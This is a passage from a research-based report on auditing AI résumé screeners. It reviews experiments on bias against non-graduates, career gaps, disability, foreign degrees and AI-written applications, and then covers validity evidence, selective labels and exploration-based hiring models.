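A language model with the auditor's prompt may also behave differently from the vendor's product, which may use a different model, remove names first, parse the résumé badly or mix the score with rules that each employer sets. Most published tests don't use an application form, so they cannot find a knockout rule. A trial account is closer to the real product. Privacy International used one on Talenteria to set a knockout question that asked applicants to list the programming languages they knew. An answer that included C++, Python and Rust got one star out of four and the label "No match", partly because Java and C# were missing. The company said such questions were meant for strict requirements such as licenses, and that paying customers get guidance that the trial did not include. An employer's own settings could be stricter or looser than the trial settings or the company's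 guidance.

Cutoffs are just as hard to determine from outside. When the same campaigners set Talenteria to reject scores below 6, the software rejected two candidates with a score of 2.83 but not others with the same score. A two-point difference in score may decide the outcome for a candidate near the cutoff but have no effect on one far from it, so an auditor who doesn't know the cutoff should report results across a range of possible cutoffs.

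Passing a screen also does not mean getting a job. Kline, Rose and Walters recorded only whether employers made contact, because fictitious applicants cannot attend interviews. Tests of language models measure only the model's answer, before a recruiter has read anything. The recruiter may ignore the score, follow it, or read the rest of the résumé less generously after seeing a low score, and a test with invented applicants cannot show which.

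## How screeners treat missing degrees, career gaps and unusual résumés

Most matched-résumé tests vary the name, but some experiments vary the qualifications, dates or wording. These are more relevant to non-traditional applicants, though several are small, and some common types of applicant rarely appear in them.

### A missing degree

Even without a rule about degrees, a classifier trained on past hiring decisions can learn to prefer graduates, and a general-purpose language model may pick up the same preference from its training text.

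The most direct test is Chupilkin (2026), *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, which covers 18 language models from 12 developers. Each model read short profiles, rather than résumés, of applicants for a job as operations manager at a logistics company. It then rated how strongly it recommended each applicant for a final interview, from 0 to 100. Every applicant had eight years of directly relevant experience, managed 15 people, had every essential skill and had earned strong performance ratings for three years. The profiles differed only in sex, race, age, citizenship and whether the applicant had an undergraduate degree. Each model rated each of the 32 profiles ten times.

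Having a degree raised the rating by 2.13 points on average (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.85). All 18 models favored graduates, 16 of them by a statistically significant margin. No other attribute had as large an effect. Black applicants scored 1.14 points above white ones, women 0.37 above men, and older applicants 0.38 below younger ones.

The paper's title draws attention to white men without degrees, who averaged 92.71, the lowest of the eight groups defined by sex, race and education. Nearly all of their shortfall from the overall average of 94.68 comes from the separate effects of those three traits. If the effects simply added together, the group would average 92.86, only about 0.15 points higher. The missing degree accounts for more than half of the 3.66-point gap between them and Black women with degrees, the highest-rated group.

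The 18 models agreed, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size is much less so. Ratings bunched near the top of the scale, and 14% were exactly 100, which left little room for a degree to raise them. Every applicant was also strong in all other respects, and a degree should matter least for such applicants. The army sergeant applying to be a data analyst has never worked as an analyst, so a missing degree might count against her more. The test also covered only one job, and its profiles stated outright that the applicant had no degree, whereas a résumé just leaves it out.

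The effect of a two-point gap on a 100-point scale depends on how widely scores spread and how many applicants the employer wants. Suppose scores for graduates and non-graduates both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and graduates average 2.13 points higher. A cutoff that passes half of the graduates passes about 42% of the non-graduates, a ratio of 0.83. A cutoff that passes the top tenth of graduates passes about 6.8% of non-graduates, a ratio of 0.68.

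An auditor should first check the employer's records for jobs that list no degree requirement, to see whether non-graduates pass screening at a lower rate than graduates with similar experience. A lower rate is only weak evidence of bias, because the two groups may differ in other ways. The auditor should then add a degree to a sample of the non-graduates' applications and score them again. If the scores rise, the tool is giving higher scores for the degree itself.

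### The name of the school

Other experiments keep the degree and change the college. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) used 400 real pairs of job descriptions and résumés, ten for each of 40 occupational groups. The researchers made 80 versions of each pair by changing the applicant's name and college. The colleges were Ivy League, historically Black, women's or lesser-known schools. Twelve models rated each version's match to the job from 1 to 10.

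The researchers then counted the occupations in which each attribute influenced the scores. In LLaMA-1, the oldest model in its family, gender influenced scores in about 60% of occupations and race in about 80%. Both effects nearly disappeared in the later LLaMA and GPT-4 models. Education effects persisted, rising from 20% of occupations in LLaMA-3 to 40% in LLaMA-3.1. Iso and colleagues concluded that developers had largely dealt with bias from explicit attributes such as gender and race, but not with implicit bias from education.

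The 40% figure measures how often an effect appeared, not how large it was. In LLaMA-3.1, the largest average difference between graduates of women's colleges and Ivy League graduates was 0.034 points on the ten-point scale. Graduates of historically Black colleges scored slightly above Ivy League graduates. For GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, every average difference was below 0.01 points. The true effects may be larger, because averaging lets opposite effects in different occupations cancel, and the researchers' regression method shrinks its estimates toward zero. Still, this is evidence of a small and inconsistent preference among schools, and it doesn't show how these models treat someone with no degree.

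Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of a school's prestige separately from that of its country. Four language models gave scores from 0 to 10 to candidates who differed only in their school, which was MIT, the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM), Framingham State University in Massachusetts or the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. When the task was hiring a research scientist, attending MIT or UNAM, the two prestigious schools, added 0.16 points.

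The researchers ran similar tests on scholarships, business loans, health research grants and policy proposals. Across these four settings and hiring combined, they report that a school's prestige mattered 1.5 times as much as its country's wealth, but in hiring alone the country effect was slightly larger. More encouragingly for applicants from obscure colleges, a stated achievement outweighed the school's name in the combined results. A publication in *Nature* instead of a little-known journal added 1.94 points, compared with 0.34 for MIT instead of Guayaquil.

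In *Prestige over merit* (2025), a study of bias in academic peer review, a language model wrote CVs for invented academics from only a name, a field and an institution. It gave people at prestigious institutions tenure far more often, along with more publications and citations. A model screening job applicants may fill in missing information the same way, which would hurt applicants from little-known schools most when their résumés contain little else. *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities* (2024) reported a similar association between elite universities and key technology jobs, but the models it tested are now old.

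An auditor can swap school names on real applications and compare how much the scores change for short and long résumés. If they change more for short ones, the model is probably using the school name as a substitute for information the applicant left out.

### Career gaps

Even without a knockout rule or extra weight on recent jobs, a career gap reduces an applicant's total years of experience. According to one summary that Privacy International collected from Talenteria's software, a candidate for a legal job had less than three years of relevant experience, below the seven-year threshold for a higher score. An applicant who entered the profession eight years ago and took two years off to raise a child would also miss that threshold.

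Few published experiments add parental leave or an illness to a résumé and measure the change in score. Veldanda and colleagues varied maternity status in 2023, but they tested language models that are now several generations old. Chupilkin's profiles all stated that the applicant had no unexplained gaps, so they cannot show how much a gap would hurt an applicant.

Recent evidence comes mostly from asking models for their opinions. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from American, Chinese and European developers to respond to the statement that a candidate with an employment gap "performs as well on the job" as one without, and to the opposite statement. They repeated each version 30 times in each of 12 languages and converted the answers to a scale from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favor candidates with gaps. All ten models scored positive, from +0.34 for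 DeepSeek V3.2 to +1.78 for GPT-5.2.

These answers are not evidence of how the same models would score a résumé with a gap. The statement is about how people perform once hired, while a model screening résumés judges how well each one matches a job. A model can agree with the statement and still deduct points for a gap because it was told to look for recent experience. The answers also depended on wording. DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3-235B and GLM-4.7 Flash did not endorse the claim that people with gaps perform equally well, but they rejected the claim that such people perform worse. This suggests reluctance to disparage a group more than a settled judgment about it. Guey and colleagues knew of no published research on whether people with gaps perform as well after hiring, so the models can hardly have learned the answer from evidence.

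Results on age are a reason for caution because they show that opinion surveys of models and scoring experiments can point in opposite directions. In the same study, answers from nine of the ten models favored the view that organizations benefit more from hiring older workers than younger ones. But when Chupilkin had models rate applicants, older applicants scored lower, and the small models that Bone and colleagues tested also excluded older candidates more often. The studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

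Testing a gap properly takes several versions of one résumé. For the sergeant, the auditor could write these:

- eight years in the army, then the bootcamp, ending this month
- the same history, ending two years ago, with nothing after it
- the same again, with a line saying that she cared for a parent
- the same again, with a line about parental leave or medical treatment

The top two versions have equal total experience, so the difference between their scores is the penalty for being out of work. The other versions show whether an explanation helps, and whether some help less than others. If a gap explained by medical treatment lowers the score more than an unexplained gap of the same length, the employer may have a problem with disability discrimination as well as with how it treats gaps.

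The auditor can use applicant records to plot the pass rate against months since the last job. A knockout rule set at six months produces a sudden drop at that point, while a score that favors recent experience produces a gradual decline.

### Disability on the form and on the résumé

Many application forms ask about disability separately from the résumé. *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) tested what happens if a language model sees the answer. The study gave five small models three candidates with the same name, sex, race and qualifications. One reported a disability, one reported none, and one declined to answer. The models had to choose one candidate for each of 16 occupations in which disabled and non-disabled people are employed at similar rates.

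All five models chose candidates who reported no disability more often than those who reported a disability or declined to answer, and this pattern held in every occupation. GPT-4o-mini chose candidates who declined to answer even less often than those who reported a disability. Explanations elicited from the models often included the assumption that disabled people would need accommodations or adapt less well to the work. One from Mistral-7B included the suggestion that a man without a disability might be "more confident and self-assured".

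Because this was a forced choice, the size of the effect in an ordinary screen is unknown. The effect always ran in the same direction, though, and the remedy is unusually simple because scoring doesn't require the answer. The auditor should check the list of inputs to confirm that the model never receives the field.

Withholding the form from the model does not help when the résumé itself mentions disability. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) tested a CV with and without a leadership award, a scholarship, a presentation and a membership, all related to disability. These items made up less than 7% of the text, and the longer CV was objectively better because it listed achievements the original lacked. Keita and colleagues report that such awards nevertheless lowered GPT-4's ranking of the résumé. The 2024 study also checked that GPT-4 did not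 penalize extra awards unrelated to disability, so length alone does not explain the result.

This is strong evidence about one model that developers replaced long ago. The test is still easy to repeat, and it matters most for applicants whose work history has a gap because of illness. If they leave out volunteering for a patients' group to avoid a penalty, the gap will look emptier. An auditor can remove such items from real résumés and rescore the résumés. If the score goes up when an achievement is removed, the tool is penalizing what the achievement reveals.

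Human recruiters are not a neutral benchmark for automated screening. Keita and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of hiring experiments published between 2005 and 2020, which found that discrimination against disabled and older candidates was at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities.

### Foreign qualifications

A screener can miss or undervalue a foreign degree at several stages. The parser may not recognize the degree's title, a matching model may find little similarity between the school's description and the job advertisement, and a language model may rate the school lower because of its country.

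*National Origin Discrimination in Deep-learning-powered Automated Resume Screening* (2023) found bias by national origin in tools that turn a résumé's words into vectors and compare them with the job description. Newer language models work differently, and the nearest recent test is by Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache. In the hiring setting, candidates from the two American schools scored 0.19 points higher out of 10 than candidates from the Mexican and Ecuadorian ones (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.31). Across all five settings, UNAM and Framingham State scored almost the same, so a famous foreign university seems to be rated about as highly as an obscure American one.

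Their hiring test used only six scenarios, all for research scientists, and it named the school but included no other complications of training abroad. Chupilkin's applicants from non-Western countries scored 0.20 points higher than Western ones on a 100-point scale, but their profiles stated that they could legally work without sponsorship and did not say where they had studied. Neither experiment tested a case like that of a nurse from Lagos whose qualification has an unfamiliar name and whose license needs local recognition.

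For applicants with foreign degrees, the auditor should first check how often the parser leaves the education field empty, compared with domestic degrees. The auditor can then add a line stating the degree's domestic equivalent and score the résumé again to see how much of any remaining gap in scores comes from unfamiliarity with the foreign degree.

### The same facts in different words

Two applicants with the same experience can describe it very differently, and an applicant who has never worked in the field is less likely to know its conventions. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured how much presentation affects a score when the facts stay the same.

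The researchers invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations, using a US government database of job requirements. Each occupation had two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates. They wrote every résumé in five forms: the original with bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one polished like AI-written prose, and one with a scrambled layout like those a parser can produce. An automatic check rejected any version that added or lost a relevant fact, and 505 of the 510 passed.

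Six small open-weight models then scored each résumé on its own. Chen and Xiao compared the scores of every pair of candidates in an occupation, before and after the rewriting. The result changed in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B, which was best at ranking the stronger candidate higher, still changed its result in 29.6% of comparisons.

These changes include both reversals and ties that became preferences, as when two candidates both score 7 and one scores 8 after rewriting. One pair in five also matched candidates from the same tier, whose order should be close to arbitrary. The share of cases in which a clearly better candidate fell behind a weaker one must therefore be smaller than the headline figures. The models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

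The results for each type of rewriting may hint at how screeners treat unusual résumés. For Qwen2.5-7B, scrambling the layout changed 47.2% of results, polishing with AI 40.4%, converting to paragraphs 38.0% and adding words 25.2%. Parsers cause layout damage, probably more often in portfolios than in standard lists of jobs. The results of keyword methods changed only 4% to 5% of the time, but Chen and Xiao had deliberately kept the key phrases in every version. Those methods also gave the stronger candidate the higher score less than half the time.

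An auditor can repeat the exercise on real applications by reformatting a few hundred without changing any facts. The auditor should first run each original through the tool twice to measure how much its scores vary at random. If reformatting changes scores much more than a repeat run does, and the effect is larger for career changers or veterans than for others, the scores depend on how those applicants present their experience as well as on the experience itself.

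### Applications written by AI

Applicants increasingly use language models to write their résumés, and the same model may then screen those résumés. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang simulated shortlists in 24 occupations, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B as screeners. Candidates whose résumés were written by the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than candidates with human-written résumés.

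Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, asked what happens when every applicant uses AI but the tools differ. For each of ten jobs, eleven models each wrote a cover letter for each of 50 real CVs, and nine models scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the screeners saw only the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above the average for the same candidate, and letters by Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.53 points below. When the screeners also saw the CV, the largest advantage shrank to 0.12 points.

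Even this smaller preference changed who got through. For each job, the researchers gave letters written by one model to the 25 candidates a screener had ranked highest on their CVs alone, and letters written by another model to the other 25. When one model wrote all the letters, about two of the 25 stronger candidates fell below weaker ones. In the worst pairing, using two models pushed down about 1.8 more, roughly doubling the number displaced.

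The preference seems to come from measurable features of the writing. Screeners most consistently rewarded letters that resembled the job advertisement and, next most consistently, letters that were easy to read. This may put career changers at a disadvantage, because almost every model wrote letters that were harder to read for candidates whose CVs fit the job less well.

Pagan and colleagues argue that the effect favors people who can pay. They use the two models whose writing was favored least, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, to represent applicants without a subscription, because both are small enough for anyone to run at home for free. This choice is questionable, since such applicants are more likely to use a free chatbot than to install a model on a laptop. The experiment shows that the choice of tool matters, but it is weak evidence about which applicants use which tools.

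Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026) describes the best public test of this problem in commercial products. Two staff members applied for jobs through Manatal and Talenteria. One applied to ten identical listings for a legal officer, and the other applied to ten for a technologist. Each wrote a bare CV of education and work experience, then gave ChatGPT their previous jobs and the full job listing and asked it to write another CV.

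For the technologist job, Talenteria scored the human-written CV between 1.9 and 3.3 out of 10 on ten identical applications. It scored the ChatGPT version 4.57 every time but one, when it gave 4.4. Manatal gave the human-written CV a 28% match on eight of ten tries and the ChatGPT version between 55% and 78%. The ChatGPT CV scored higher even though it named no employers and had bracketed placeholder text where the degree and university should have been. Any penalty for the missing education was smaller than the gain from the borrowed wording.

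The test cannot separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of tailoring. ChatGPT was given the advertisement, while the human CVs were plain lists, and a person who copied phrases from the advertisement might have done as well. The test covered only two applicants and two jobs, so it is also weak evidence about other occupations. Still, both products favored a document with less information in it.

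Other results suggest that the scores were hard to interpret. When the campaigners added a requirement for one of the United Nations languages to the legal job on Manatal, the candidate's match rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no languages. Talenteria's automated video interviewer scored the same scripted answers anywhere from 4.9 to 6.0. Talenteria (2026) accepted that AI evaluation of this kind can vary, but said that human reviewers also weigh the same CV differently and that it was hard to comment without the underlying data. The video interview scores predate Talenteria's change of model. Manatal did not respond.

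An employer usually cannot tell which applicants used AI, so it cannot detect a preference for AI-written résumés from its selection rates. It can test for one by having several models rewrite a sample of applications without adding facts, then comparing the scores with those of the originals. Applicants who write their own résumés are not a protected group, so a large difference is mainly a reason to doubt the score.

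### How human recruiters weigh AI skills

Human recruiters penalize some of the same applicants, and one experiment measured what could offset the penalty. Stephany, Teutloff and Leone (2026), in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects*, showed pairs of invented CVs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain or the United States, and asked which candidate they would invite to interview. The recruiters made 22,195 choices for office assistant, graphic designer and software engineer jobs.

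In some pairs, one candidate was about 60 and the other about 32, with similar relevant experience. If age had not mattered, the older candidate would have been chosen half the time. Without AI skills on the CV, older candidates were chosen about 30% of the time for graphic design, 35% for office work and 38% for software engineering. Listing AI skills or certificates raised the rate to about half for older software engineers and office assistants, but helped older graphic designers less. Recruiters for design jobs were also the most skeptical of AI.

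In other pairs, one candidate had less education, such as an associate's degree instead of a bachelor's. For office assistants, the less educated candidate had a high-school diploma and a vocational certificate. Adding a short university certificate in AI raised this candidate's chance of an invitation by up to 25 percentage points. The researchers describe such certificates as a partial substitute for a bachelor's degree.

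A certificate may add little to an applicant's claim to have AI skills. In the statistical model for less educated office assistants, a university certificate had a coefficient of 1.02 and the claim alone had one of 0.93. The gap is smaller than the standard error of either estimate, 0.14. For older software engineers, the claim alone did better than any certificate. Recruiters seem to have rewarded the mention of AI skills, which any applicant can add to a résumé.

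The experiment was a survey with no job at stake, and Microsoft's AI Economy Institute funded it. It tested only AI skills as a substitute for a degree, so it is only loosely relevant to someone with a bootcamp certificate in data analysis. No language model judged the same pairs of CVs, so the results cannot show whether software is harsher or more lenient than people. An auditor could find this out for a particular tool by running the CVs through it and comparing its choices with the existing human answers. This comparison is also relevant to sex discrimination, because Stephany and colleagues point to gender disparities in the use of AI, and a tool that rewards AI skills could therefore favor one sex without considering sex.

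### Applicants with almost no direct tests

Almost no experiments seem to directly test how screeners treat bootcamp graduates or self-taught applicants. Veterans, former apprentices and people with criminal records do not appear as groups in any of these experiments, and career changers appear only indirectly, as candidates whose CVs fit the job less well. Chupilkin's category of "less than an undergraduate degree" could include most of these applicants, but a qualified electrician and someone who left school at 16 would both fall into it.

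Existing methods would cover these groups with small changes. For each group, the table gives the closest experiment and a comparison an auditor could run.

| Applicant | Closest experiment | Versions to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Bootcamp graduate | Stephany and colleagues, on AI certificates and human recruiters | Bootcamp certificate; degree in the same subject; neither |
| Former apprentice | Chupilkin, on applicants without degrees | Named apprenticeship; the same years as ordinary employment |
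| Veteran | Chen and Xiao, on wording | Duties under ranks and unit names; the same duties in civilian terms |
| Career changer | Pagan and colleagues, on weaker-fitting CVs | The same skills gained inside the field; gained outside it |
| Trained abroad | Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, on school and country | Foreign degree alone; with its domestic equivalent stated; domestic degree |
| Criminal record | None of these | The same résumé with a different answer on the form |

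The criminal-record test has to go through the application form, because the answer is seldom on the résumé.

Someone like the sergeant differs from the usual applicant in several ways at once, so testing each difference on an otherwise conventional résumé may understate her disadvantage. The auditor can instead start from her real résumé and make one feature conventional at a time. The change that raises the score most, whether to the degree, dates, job titles or wording, indicates which part of the tool to examine first.

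## Checking whether the screen picks people who can do the job

Whether a tool's preference for degrees is a flaw depends on whether people with degrees make better data analysts than people with the sergeant's experience. Validity is how well a screening score reflects or predicts ability to do the job. Selection rates cannot measure validity, and an employer defending a practice under Title VII has to show something close to it.

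A tool that picked 30% of applicants at random would select about 30% of the applicants of each race, of each sex, and with and without degrees. Its impact ratios would be close to 1, but its shortlists would be no better than chance at identifying people who can do the job. A tool can also select men and women at equal rates while measuring the credential instead of the skill, as a degree requirement does when equal shares of men and women hold degrees.

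### Tools that look fair because they cannot judge

Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested 13 versions of eight public chatbots for bias and competence. The test used three invented résumés, aimed at jobs in finance, human resources (HR) and fraud prevention, under names suggesting Black, Hispanic and white men and women. The fast version of xAI's Grok looked fair because its average scores for the finance and HR résumés were the same under every group of names.

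Webster then scored each résumé against the other two jobs. For the HR job, the fast version of ChatGPT gave the HR résumé 83 out of 100, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. In another test, Webster filled a service worker's résumé with finance terms used in ways that made no sense, such as a line about overhearing conversations on working capital. Grok scored it 92 for a job as finance director, and scored a well-written service résumé without the terms 15. ChatGPT's fast version rated both low.

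Grok's scores responded mostly to the résumé's vocabulary. That helps applicants who bluff and hurts those like the sergeant, who calls forecasting "projecting demand for spare parts". Webster worked alone and used one prompt, three white-collar jobs and free chatbots that their developers have since replaced, so the scores are weak evidence about current products. The method is still easy to copy. An auditor can submit résumés for the wrong job, and if the scores barely drop, the tool's impact ratios are not evidence of fairness.

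In a small variation, the auditor tests for credential-matching by submitting two applications for an analyst job, one from an experienced analyst without a degree and one from a history graduate who has never analyzed data. If the graduate scores higher, the tool is measuring the degree rather than the ability to do the job.

### Content, criterion and construct evidence

Industrial psychologists traditionally recognize three kinds of evidence that a selection procedure is valid. The Uniform Guidelines used the same three.

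| Evidence | What it has to show | What the employer needs | Example for the analyst job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The procedure is a fair sample of the work | A job analysis, which documents what people in the job do | An exercise in cleaning and summarizing a real data set |
| Criterion | People with higher scores perform better | Scores and performance measures for enough people | Comparing screening scores with error rates a year after hiring |
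| Construct | The score measures a trait, and the trait matters in the job | Evidence for both links | Showing that a game measures attention to detail and that attentive analysts do better |

A degree requirement can have content validity if what the course covers resembles what the job involves, which was the test in the guidelines. A statistics degree might meet that test for an analyst. Requiring any bachelor's degree is much harder to defend this way, because degrees in music and statistics have so little in common.

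Vendors mostly offer something like criterion evidence, but they often use the wrong criterion. Eightfold checked its Match Score against later hiring decisions, and pymetrics trained its models on current employees. Both approaches measure agreement with the employer's choices, which may have been good or bad.

### Selective labels

Criterion evidence is incomplete because an employer can observe job performance only for the people it hired, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose 600 graduates and 400 people without degrees applied for analyst jobs over several years. The employer hired 100 graduates, 70 of whom did well, and three people without degrees, two of whom did well.

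The success rate is 70% for the graduates and 67% for the three people without degrees, but the second figure is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 79% for the graduates and from 9% to 99% for the other three. Even if all three had done well, the interval would still extend down to 29%. These three are also probably unusual, since a recruiter who makes an exception to a degree rule has some reason for it, so their records are weak evidence about the 397 people the employer rejected.

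Most employers can't collect enough data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 60%, an employer would need to hire about 350 people from each group. A vendor might collect enough by pooling data on the same job from many customers.

A model trained on these records can be even more misleading than the records. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes two common ways of getting more training data, both of which treat a past rejection as proof that the applicant was weak. The first counts everyone the employer rejected as a failure. In the example, this makes the success rate 70 out of 600 for graduates (11.7%) and two out of 400 for the rest (0.5%), so the model predicts that graduates are 23 times as likely to succeed. The second trains the model to predict the recruiters' decisions, which in the example favored graduates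 22 to 1.

An algorithm trained on human decisions can sometimes improve on them. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, uses a formal model to argue that this depends on how inconsistent the humans were. If recruiters sometimes advance people they would usually reject, the data contain a kind of accidental experiment, and an algorithm can learn from it that the usual rejections were mistakes. If recruiters are consistently biased, the algorithm will copy the bias or make it worse.

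A knockout rule that rejects everyone without a degree keeps an employer from learning whether those applicants could do the job. Recruiters reading applications by hand let a few people without degrees through, but software that enforces the rule lets none through, so the employer gets no new evidence against the rule. The employer could collect some by exempting a random 5% of applicants from the rule and reviewing them as usual.

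### Range restriction and biased ratings

Employers also tend to hire people with similar scores, which hides the relationship between scores and performance. This is called range restriction. If *r* is the correlation among all applicants, and *s* is the standard deviation of scores among the people hired divided by that among all applicants, the correlation among the people hired is

*r*ₕ = *rs* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*s*²)

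Suppose the score has a correlation of 0.40 with performance among all applicants, which would be good for a hiring test, and the employer hires the top 10%. If scores follow a bell curve, their standard deviation among the people hired is 0.41 times that among all applicants, and the correlation among the people hired is only about 0.18. Detecting a correlation of 0.40 takes about 47 people, but detecting 0.18 takes about 250. An employer could easily conclude, wrongly, that the score doesn't predict performance.

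Researchers can rearrange the formula to estimate *r* if they assume the relationship is linear and the employer selected on the score alone. This doesn't work for a strict degree requirement. If everyone hired has a degree, *s* is zero, and no correction can help because there are no hires without degrees to compare them with.

The measure of performance may be biased too. Suppose half of a company's analysts have degrees, and all of them work equally well, but managers rate those without degrees 0.3 points lower on a five-point scale. If the standard deviation of the ratings is 0.8, the correlation between degrees and ratings is 0.19 (0.3 × 0.5 / 0.8). A validation study would then find that degrees predict performance, although they predict only the managers' opinion. The screening score can also falsely appear to predict performance if managers see it before they rate anyone. Li and colleagues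 cite research in which managers wrongly rated women as having less potential.

An auditor should compare managers' ratings with measures that managers don't control, such as error rates or time to finish standard tasks, separately for each group. Time in the job is a popular measure because payroll records it, but someone who is excellent at the work may leave because the schedule clashes with caring for a parent.

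### Pairs with a known better candidate

An outside auditor has no performance data. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) works without that data by constructing pairs of résumés in which one candidate is better by design. The researchers took 186 job descriptions from the recruiting platform Greenhouse and had language models list each job's required and preferred qualifications, then write a résumé with exactly the required ones. They made weaker candidates by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger candidates by adding the same number of preferred ones. To make equally qualified candidates, they reworded a résumé and added signals of race or sex to the copies.

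Nine language models then compared the résumés in each pair and could choose either candidate or abstain. The right answer is to choose the stronger candidate, or to abstain if the two are tied. The table gives results for five of the models, and the ranges show how results differed between résumés written by Claude and by Gemini.

| Model | Right choice, one qualification apart | Right choice, three apart | Abstained on ties (software jobs) |
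|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

Llama 3.3 70B did no better on the closest pairs than a coin toss, which would be right 50% of the time, because it abstained so often. Its frequent abstentions also explain its high score on ties. Most of the models' mistakes were abstentions, and for the typical model only about 7% of mistakes were choices of the weaker candidate. How much an abstention harms the stronger candidate depends on what the employer does next, and the harm is small if a person reads both résumés.

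Newer and larger models generally did better, and all the models tested have since been superseded, so current ones may do better still. The test is easier than real screening. When the researchers used real résumés from a Reddit forum, the rate of correct choices fell by an average of nine percentage points. They describe passing their test as necessary but not sufficient for validity.

The test has a more basic problem for non-traditional applicants because it assumes the job description is correct about what the job requires. If an advertisement requires a bachelor's degree, removing the degree makes a candidate "weaker" by definition, so a model can get the pair right only by preferring the graduate. The models were slightly better at pairs that differed in educational credentials (85% right) than at pairs that differed in soft skills such as curiosity (81%).

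The test also doesn't apply to most real choices involving these applicants, because it counts one candidate as better only if she has everything the other has and something more. The sergeant has eight years of supply work and a bootcamp certificate, and a recent graduate has a degree and an internship. Neither has everything the other has, so the test doesn't identify either as the better candidate.

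An auditor can adapt the test by moving the degree to the list of irrelevant features. The tool should then abstain when two candidates differ only in whether they have a degree. Running both versions of the test shows how strongly the tool weighs the degree, but only evidence about the job can establish whether the degree is relevant.

Two other experiments with known right answers suggest that validity depends on the setup as well as the model. In Chen and Xiao's wording experiment, the six models gave the stronger candidate the higher score 55% to 78% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B did so 78% of the time with prompts in the chat format it was trained on and 62% with plain text, and employers rarely know which format their vendor uses.

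Roy and colleagues, who built their résumés by the Castleman method, also had four models check off which qualifications each résumé showed. All four reliably detected added qualifications, but the share of missing required qualifications they detected ranged from 26% (MiniMax-M3) to 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro). With the weakest model, screening by such a checklist would usually credit people with required skills their résumés never mentioned, even though the method looks transparent.

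### Hiring as exploration

Li and colleagues address selective labels differently, by changing whom the employer interviews so that it learns about people it has seldom hired. They treat hiring as a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts and has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying others that might be better.

The researchers had data on 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company, from January 2016 to April 2019, for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés alone, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire. The researchers trained two models on the 2016–17 applications, then used each to select the same number of interviewees from the later applications as the recruiters had.

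The supervised-learning model estimates an applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed and picks the people with the highest chances. This is how most commercial hiring models work, as far as the researchers could tell. The exploration model starts from the same estimate and adds a bonus for applicants who differ from the people in its data:

score = estimated chance of being hired + α*B*, where *B* = √((*x* − *x̄*)′*V*⁻¹(*x* − *x̄*))

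Here *x* is the list of the applicant's characteristics, *x̄* is the average of those characteristics in the training data, and *V* measures how much past interviewees varied around that average. The bonus is largest for characteristics that are rare in the data. The researchers set α at 1.96, so the score is roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval for the applicant's chance of being hired. Both models added the results of their choices to their data after every 100 applicants.

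With a single yes/no characteristic, the formula simplifies. If the data cover *n*₀ people with degrees and *n*₁ without, the bonus for someone without a degree is 1.96 × √(*n*₀/(*n*₁(*n*₀ + *n*₁))). For a graduate, *n*₀ and *n*₁ swap places. Suppose the company has interviewed 100 graduates, and its estimated chance of hiring is 30% for graduates and 20% for other applicants. Assume these estimates stay the same as it interviews more people without degrees.

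| People without degrees interviewed so far | Score without a degree | Score with a degree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 + 1.12 = 1.32 | 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.20 + 0.31 = 0.51 | 0.30 + 0.09 = 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.20 + 0.14 = 0.34 | 0.30 + 0.14 = 0.44 |

After three interviews, the bonus is larger than any possible gap between two probabilities, so the model picks everyone without a degree first. By about the 54th interview, the model has enough evidence in favor of graduates to rank them first. The company made about five fewer hires because of those 51 extra interviews. If the estimate for people without degrees had instead risen to 35%, they would have stayed ahead, and the company would have learned that it had been wrong to ignore them. Supervised learning would have kept choosing graduates in both cases.

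In the real data, the methods chose very different people:

| Method | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Women's share | Share hired if interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploration | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

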